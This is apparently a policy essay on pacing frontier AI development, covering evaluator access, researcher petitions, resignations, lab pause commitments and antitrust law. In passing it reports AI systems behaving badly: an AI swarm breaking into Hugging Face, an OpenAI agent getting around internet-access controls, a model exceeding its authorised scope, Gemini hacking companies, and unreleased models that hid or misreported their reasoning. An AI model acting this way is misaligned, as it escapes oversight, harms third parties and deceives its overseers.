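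Readers can't check METR's reasoning, though, because Anthropic could redact anything from this review and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup could show others how to go faster. He may well be right, and the same worry would apply to almost any detailed public report on automated research.

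A foreign government would have more reason for doubt than an American reader. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it relies on companies for access and for free use of their models. It also belongs to a consortium run by the US government's standards agency and works with British and European official bodies. Those official ties make METR more credible in Washington and London, but in Beijing they would look like reasons to suspect that it served American interests. Evaluators appointed directly by the US government would look worse. American officials would be just as wary of evaluators chosen by Alibaba or the Chinese government to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

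Each country could place its own evaluators in the other's laboratories. But a Chinese evaluator with employee-like access at Anthropic would see the methods that McCandlish wanted to keep out of a written report. This is the conflict that Coe and Vaynman described, and it is worse in a laboratory than in a data centre of sealed servers, because the evaluator has to understand the research to judge whether it breaks the rules.

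The two governments could agree that evaluators will report only the answers to a few set questions, such as whether anyone used a given model for capability research before day 60. Evaluators from both sides could check the usage records for those answers in a neutral facility like the one Harack and colleagues propose for network data. The answers would be only as reliable as the records. If a company ran forbidden research on undeclared chips, that research would not appear in its records, so even this check would depend on knowing where the chips are.

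## What AI researchers have asked for, and what followed

Waiting periods, capability limits and embedded evaluators only take effect if a company or government agrees to them. Researchers have sought that agreement mainly through joint statements, some addressed to AI companies, some to governments and some to no specific audience.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, organised three of the best-known appeals: the principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, the pause letter of March 2023 and the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Since October 2023, small groups of Chinese and Western scientists have met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the Nobel peace laureate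 Maria Ressa announced a call for "red lines", limits that no AI system or developer should cross.

| Statement | Signatories | Request | Addressee | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers | Developers should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" and strictly control self-improving AI | AI developers in general | California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but they bound nobody |
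| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk | "Pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories refused | No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI in July |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman | Make the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Nobody in particular | Britain announced an AI safety summit eight days later |
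| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts | In 2024: no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Governments and developers | More meetings, but no binding red lines |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | An international agreement on red lines "by the end of 2026" | Governments | No agreement by early December 2026 |
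| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 100,000 people, including Hinton and Bengio | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody in particular | No international prohibition |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | 1,134 employees of frontier companies at first, later 1,386 | Tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | The US government | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter; the United States and China announced a dialogue in September, with no limits on development |

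The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of them. None of them signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement, either of which would have stopped much of their work. Famous signatures on a statement are therefore poor evidence that the signers would accept a limit.

The pause letter made the most precise demand, for a pause that covered all the main developers and that others could verify, but it did not explain how anyone would verify it. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which was probably its plan regardless of the letter.

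### The employees' letter of July 2026

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a seven-sentence statement, write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI improving faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

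They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and name no threshold, institution or deadline. Some readers missed this, including Gold, whose CNN report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* said that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

The letter came out on July 28 with 1,134 names, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It had 1,224 a day later and 1,386 by September 19. Only 162 people joined in those seven weeks, even though OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face break-in and several Anthropic researchers publicly warned of extinction during that time. The organisers had probably already reached most people willing to sign. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped them, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to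 pace automated research*.

On the first evening, Andrew Trask, who leads the non-profit OpenMined, searched the list for company names and found 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including DeepMind. He compared these counts with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. By his figures, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. The share among researchers was presumably higher, because the LinkedIn totals include salespeople and lawyers. Nearly all the signatories at launch came from these three companies, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* also lists staff from Meta, Microsoft, Thinking Machines and the French company Mistral.

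Senior scientists signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* more readily than most chief executives did. Its 20 lead signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, were not on that list in the letter's first days but had joined it by September. Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Musk were still not on it then. The list also included nobody from a Chinese company, so American officials can learn little from the letter about whether Chinese researchers would press their own government in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, Meta declined to comment to CNN, and thezvi called SpaceXAI's absence conspicuous.

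The personal comments beside the signatures show how little the signatories agree on. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

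They also disagree about who should act first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would begin with more openness at home about training runs and internal use of new models, because voters and officials can't decide on the pace of work they can't see. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thinks the United States and China could start without everyone else. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, believes pacing works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

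All these people could sign the same letter because it asked for tools instead of a slowdown, which also suited people who thought a slowdown premature. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it. Building the tools first makes practical sense because engineers may need years to develop reliable checks, and a government that waited until it wanted a limit would have no trustworthy way to enforce one.

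Asking for tools costs the signatories' employers no revenue, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the request. The 1,386 signatures don't prove that every signatory supports a slowdown, or that the companies would support one when the time came.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, called the letter progress but thought it was "softpedaling". He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing would close it, and would not begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow. He objected that the word "pace" was vague and wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop. Thezvi agreed that this would have been better but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". That seems right, given the signatories' comments.

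Opponents of coordination saw even preparing for a deal as a step towards international tyranny, or suspected the companies of protecting their profits. A profit motive is hard to rule out, but limits on frontier AI would restrict the leading companies first, and some of the most committed signatories want limits that would badly hurt their own employers.

The letter also contains no evidence for officials that automated research is about to accelerate. In a September 2026 paper, more than 20 researchers warned that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable in the coming years, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported. This would happen through what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. Some of the paper's extrapolations, which the researchers call tentative, suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects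 by mid-2028. That gives officials a date to plan around, but such forecasts assume that recent trends continue, and an AI system that could complete a long project would not necessarily speed up the whole field by much.

### Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are modelled loosely on Pugwash. Their participants include Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has also taken part. The first four meetings took place in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between October 2023 and July 2025.

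In Beijing in March 2024, participants listed things no AI system should be able to do, including improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its developers. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai, they asked developers to provide assurances that powerful models are safe before deploying them.

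Chinese and Western scientists were able to agree on such a list, which is useful evidence that they share the basic worry. Applying the list would be harder than agreeing on it. It includes autonomous cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The Hugging Face break-in caused no known loss on that scale, so two governments could argue for a long time about whether it had crossed the line. The line on self-improvement has a similar gap. Claude "leads" a quarter of Anthropic's AI research while people supervise, which probably counts as human approval even if the supervisors understand less and less of the work.

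These meetings can give officials wording they can use and contacts with people the other government trusts. They are less useful for establishing what the latest models can do, because most participants work at universities and institutes.

### Scarce skills

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield examined six years of campaigns that AI researchers directed at employers, colleagues and governments. He attributed their successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power. Companies wanted many more skilled AI researchers than existed, so they had reason to listen to people they couldn't easily replace. The idea about shared culture comes from the same work on expert communities that Adler applied to nuclear strategists.

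One of those campaigns took place at Google, which in 2017 had taken a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to help analysts pick out objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and about a dozen people resigned. By June Google had announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The campaign changed Google's policy but had much less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors. Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

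OpenAI's staff used the threat to leave even more effectively in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But they were defending the company's growth, and a planned sale of employee shares was at stake. Threatening to leave over safety would go against employees' financial interests, and far fewer would probably do it.

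By 2026 the most sought-after researchers could earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives had to embrace regulation to keep them. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff claim some credit for moving the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised.

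OpenAI says its policy follows what it sees in its technology. Curi's sources add that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour. All of these explanations could be true. The staff's influence may also have hurt the company's standing in Washington, where a source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

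Skilled staff can also help without confronting anyone. IFP estimates that barely 50 people work on the technical side of verification, which suggests that a few dozen engineers from the leading companies could make a large difference. These engineers know how training runs work and how someone might disguise one. Building a verification device would not make a government adopt it, but it would remove one of the best excuses for not trying.

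### Resignations and dissent

Researchers who believe their company is acting dangerously can leave and explain why. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, but over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Lists of departing researchers often don't separate such different motives.

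Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more attention because senior colleagues who stayed supported him. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

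Statements like these could help researchers coordinate by making private worries public. A researcher who thinks colleagues are comfortable with the pace may keep quiet, and those colleagues may be keeping quiet for the same reason. Coxon said executives and senior researchers often sounded calmer in the press than they did in private. A joint demand becomes easier once everyone knows the others are worried, much as two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model may need only to expect restraint from each other to hold back.

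Leaving has drawbacks, though. David Robinson, an important member of OpenAI's safety systems team, left in late September and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). He presumably reached more readers than he could have from inside, but he could no longer influence OpenAI's decisions directly. Some who leave also start rivals. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic over worries about safety, and Sutskever set up Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous, so these departures may have increased the danger even if each new company is more careful than the last.

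On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). All three had recently posted about AI safety, and the case involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) connects the three to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

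The three replied that they had followed the working norms of the time and had discussed their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They warned that the firings could make former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI answered on October 9 that it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the company's full reply. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence, which OpenAI has kept private. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether, and embedded evaluators depend on staff willing to talk.

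Some employees now speak anonymously instead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were hard or impossible to contain in tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, some wanted to stop training new ones, and others thought the problem could be fixed. The debate is probably real, given the number of sources, but outsiders cannot check their claims about the models or tell how many of their colleagues agree.

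An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Testimony could carry more weight than anonymous quotations, since lawmakers can ask follow-up questions and witnesses risk prosecution for lying. William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had already testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, but no federal limit on AI development followed.

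### What followed the letters and what they caused

Britain announced its AI safety summit eight days after the extinction statement, and in November 2023 the United States and China both signed a declaration there on the risks of AI. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify, but the government was already interested. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had discussed existential threats with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before the statement came out.

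The effect of the employees' letter of 2026 is also hard to establish. OpenAI held back training runs that summer, and in September the American and Chinese governments announced their dialogue. But the Hugging Face break-in happened before the letter and both of these events. It gave OpenAI a direct reason to stop and repair its systems, gave governments something to discuss, and probably brought in signatures too. There is very little public evidence that an official or executive changed a plan because of the letter.

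Amodei's September essay on pacing appeared within days of the posts by Coxon and Hubinger. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, recounts the events in that order. But Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked tools for pacing, and Amodei signed the employees' letter in July, so his staff more likely affected the essay's timing or tone than his basic position. Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "HOAX", so researchers probably had not persuaded him, the person their letter most needed to reach.

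Maven is a much stronger case because the staff made a specific demand of someone who could grant it, some of them resigned, and Google did what they asked within weeks. A commenter on thezvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, whereas this one was meant to change government policy, where physicists had little success. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give officials cover to act. Letters to governments may usually work this way, by making a decision safer for politicians who already lean towards it, but they probably won't persuade those who don't.

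If so, staff might achieve more by asking their own companies for steps a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, recording who uses new models for research, or paying engineers to work on verification. A company could take any of these steps without falling far behind, and governments would later need all of them to check an agreement.

### What limits researchers

Money discourages some people from speaking out, but not everyone. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Anthropic's listing in November gave the shares a market price, which makes such a sacrifice easier to measure. The listing may also make some employees rich enough to leave, so it could either increase or reduce dissent.

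Confidentiality terms once restricted former employees too. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, and after the terms became public, OpenAI released former staff from them. California's frontier AI law now protects some safety staff who tell the authorities or a manager about a catastrophic danger. It doesn't protect someone who gives confidential material to an outside non-profit, although non-profits often have the relevant expertise.

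Disagreement about the risk weakens any threat to resign. If only the most worried tenth of a research team left, the rest could continue the work, and would on average be less worried than the full team had been. Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed the July letter when it launched. Many of them had probably never considered it or had nothing to do with research, but a walkout would need many of them to join.

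Researchers may also become easier to replace. Thezvi urged them to organise soon because their leverage would probably decline. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads keeps rising, the company could lose many of its researchers and still build its next model, just when they would most want to stop it.

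## What the laboratories have asked for and what they have done

Unlike their employees, the heads of frontier companies can carry out some of their own requests. The fairest test of their sincerity is whether they take the steps that don't depend on their rivals.

### What they asked for

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival qualified, so it could always have found a reason to keep competing. In April 2026 it published new principles that omit the promise, according to Euronews (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief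 executive, had been saying since 2024 that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, so if the promise had stayed in place, OpenAI might soon have had to explain why Anthropic did not qualify.

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and restrict their use. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year, which is close to what Amodei proposed three years later. Also in May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead. He may have changed his mind about the risk, but a new administration that disliked such rules had also taken office.

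Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic called in June 2026 for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause frontier AI development together. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

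These conditions are sensible and resemble those that sustain restraint in a repeated game, but the promise requires Anthropic to give up nothing until its competitors act. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic was making a genuine call to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Anthropic was right to warn people but had understated how hard control would be.

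Also in June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outside testers check powerful models for hacking ability, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. The government could then block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. By September he went further and wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he worried that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

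His September plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Companies would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law stood in the way. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News, he thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to achieve. He sees testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, as harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI as harder still.

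*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He had been moving toward this position since the break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that AI development might need pacing so that society could harden itself.

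Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the plan. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. His argument is fair for faults that customers notice, but in July the victim was another company, and OpenAI's customers had no particular reason to leave.

On September 23 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. The United States and China each have a veto there, so the council could not impose a limit that either opposed.

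By the end of November, Amodei and OpenAI differed on who should set the limits. Amodei wants Congress to set them by law, although he considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on shared standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI gives governments no specific role and does not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

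### Promises that no law enforced

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, let outsiders test them, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. On protecting weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing publicly about it would also have scored zero, so the scores are a better measure of what companies disclosed than of what they did.

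Sixteen companies made a stricter promise in Seoul in May 2024. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below them. One signatory was Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published since then, none of them from China, against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The criteria were demanding, since a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52 percent. But most companies had failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and the Seoul promise means very little unless they do.

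Companies have also been slow to report problems. In September 2026 Google reported that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies the previous May. Google made the report after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An incident channel between governments would be of little use if they heard about incidents that late.

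The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026, is the newest voluntary commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei saw it as a step towards embedded evaluators across the industry. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the audit won't slow the company down if those procedures set no limit.

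In 2023 Anthropic committed in its safety policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment, saying it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

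That is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. After the change, the company promised little more than to slow down when it could do so without losing the race. A foreign government deciding how far to trust an American company's written commitments could reasonably consider that this one lasted less than two and a half years.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

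| When | What the company held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: its Mythos model | The model's hacking ability |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest models, and its largest planned run until August 28 | Repairs after the Hugging Face break-in |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had got around controls on internet access |
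| From September 28 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next base model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Most of these dates and reasons come from the companies themselves. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Its pauses also followed failures, which gave it legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thought about pacing.

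Anthropic's six-week delay is somewhat better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says no particular incident forced it. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls the delay substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and stopped all progress for six weeks, it would lose half of it. But Anthropic delayed only the first stage of training for one model. At the doubled pace METR had estimated, the company could stop completely for six weeks in every 26 and still advance about 1.5 times as fast as it did before the doubling.

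Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, complains. The post also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on October 26, so part of Amodei's announcement was not new. The prospectus does make the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new Claude models on September 22 and November 9.

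Amodei has written that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. If so, that was a bigger sacrifice than the six weeks, though the estimate is again his own. Some organisations did get Mythos early through Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to search important systems for security flaws. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, AI Central cites an argument that even this arrangement could break US antitrust law.

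### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend the agreement by showing that it did some good. If AI companies agreed to stop developing and releasing new models, a court could well treat that as an agreement to limit output.

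Felstead doubts that a safety argument would succeed even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, also cites a 1990 case in which lawyers for poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The court ruled against them even though better pay might have meant a better defence for their clients.

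A more reliable pause may carry more legal risk. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the companies have little reason to trust each other to pause. If they sign a contract with checks and penalties, the contract proves that they agreed to hold back. If each company instead hired the same auditor to run the tests and order the pauses, the arrangement would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still limit another's output.

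Some lawyers are more hopeful. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output and is therefore lawful. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies created their own antitrust problem by talking about a slowdown, when they could have announced joint safety procedures and let slower releases follow. Joint procedures can still cause legal trouble if companies agree not to go beyond them. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required.

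Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they have no leaked documents and rely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as an offer and an acceptance by companies that knew the legal risk. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, but do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Critics of the companies say they never really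 agreed to slow down, and much the same point may be the companies' best defence.

To protect a pause, the government could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Biden administration withdrew in December 2024, and promise to judge safety pauses under the rule of reason. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends this procedure for narrow projects. But neither step would stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages, or state attorneys general from bringing their own cases. Congress could pass an exemption, though companies would still be exposed to antitrust law in Europe. It could also order every frontier developer to stop at a set threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring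 with its competitors, but he does not expect it soon.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption. Officials from both parties are unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, says everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an exemption together (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, says the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

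Kanter is probably right about warnings and test methods. In a 2014 statement, the government accepted that companies may share technical information about cyberattacks. But the statement does not cover agreements about the pace of development, which a slowdown would need. Lehane has said that OpenAI needs no waiver to talk to its rivals about safety, but the shared limits that OpenAI proposed in November go well beyond talking. An agreement among competitors not to build a model above a certain score would be an agreement to limit the quality of their products.

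### Whether the companies want rules that favour them

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). In August 2026 Sacks argued that requiring approval before release would leave models in long queues and handicap the United States against China. After Amodei's September essay, he called the request for an exemption a pretext for a cartel.

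The suspicion has some basis, because tests and audits take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's, and Anthropic already does many of them. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objects to a few large companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

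Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, thinks Anthropic's leaders "aren’t faking it". Fortune (2026) answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model, so the comparison proves little. The details of what Amodei wants are a better reply. thezvi quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress does, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would normally want the opposite on both points.

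Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but complains that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first and was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also doubts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will stay independent, because they may hope to join the company later. METR's refusal to take payment for its assessments does not remove that temptation.

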